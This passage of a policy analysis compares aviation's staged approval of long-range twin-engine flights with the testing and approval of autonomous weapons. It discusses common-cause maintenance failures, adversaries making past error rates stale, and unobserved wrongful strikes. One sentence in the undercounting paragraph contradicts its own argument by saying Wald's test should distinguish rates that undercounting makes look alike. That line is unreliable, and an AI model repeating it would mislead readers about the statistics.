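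Regulators also addressed failures that share a single cause. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals out of all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and the engines lost their oil over the sea near Miami. The crew restarted one and landed safely. The rules for long flights now limit when the same mechanic may do the same work on both engines of an aircraft. The closest equivalent for weapons would be to avoid installing the same software update on every copy of a weapon on the same day.

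In 1995, just before it carried its first paying passengers, the Boeing 777 received permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. The approval relied on an unusually demanding programme of engine and flight tests instead of a service record. But Boeing's engineers had long records of similar engines on similar routes and knew which failures to test for. That weakens the 777 as a precedent for armed forces that need a weapon quickly and want to replace years of use with good testing.

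### How far the comparison holds

An airliner engine's shutdown rate last year is usually a good guide to this year's, because no enemy is studying its service record for ways to stop it. A weapon's error rate may be a poor guide within a month if the enemy has learned to disguise its drones as friendly ones. Staged approval for weapons therefore needs an expiry date for evidence, which regulators had much less reason to impose on engines.

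Airline failures are also hard to hide, because pilots notice when an engine stops and the rules require the airline to report it. An army, however, may never learn that its drone struck the wrong truck 100 miles behind the front. If observers find only one wrongful engagement in five, a weapon with a true error rate of 1 per cent will appear to have a rate of 0.2 per cent, and Wald's test should be able to distinguish between those two rates.

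Failures also harm different people in aviation and in war. An airline that loses an aircraft loses its passengers, its crew and much of its business, and an independent regulator can withdraw its permission to fly. The Pentagon approves its own weapons and does not depend on the civilians near a target for business. Even the airline system did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and the regulator in that case had relied heavily on Boeing's assessments.

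Armed forces could still copy one practice from aviation, whatever enemy they face. Aviation regulators count engine shutdowns, nearly all of which end in a safe landing, rather than waiting for crashes. An army could likewise count wrong target choices, including those that an operator stopped or that led to a harmless miss.

The precedent fits best where an army can see the result of every engagement, as with a gun defending its own base or ship. Friendly aircraft there usually have transponders, cameras record each shot, and crews will complain about near misses. The precedent fits worst for a loitering munition that attacks beyond radio range and destroys its own recording. An army could still test its software on a test range, but it could rarely learn enough from combat to justify a wider search area, even if many launches appeared to succeed.
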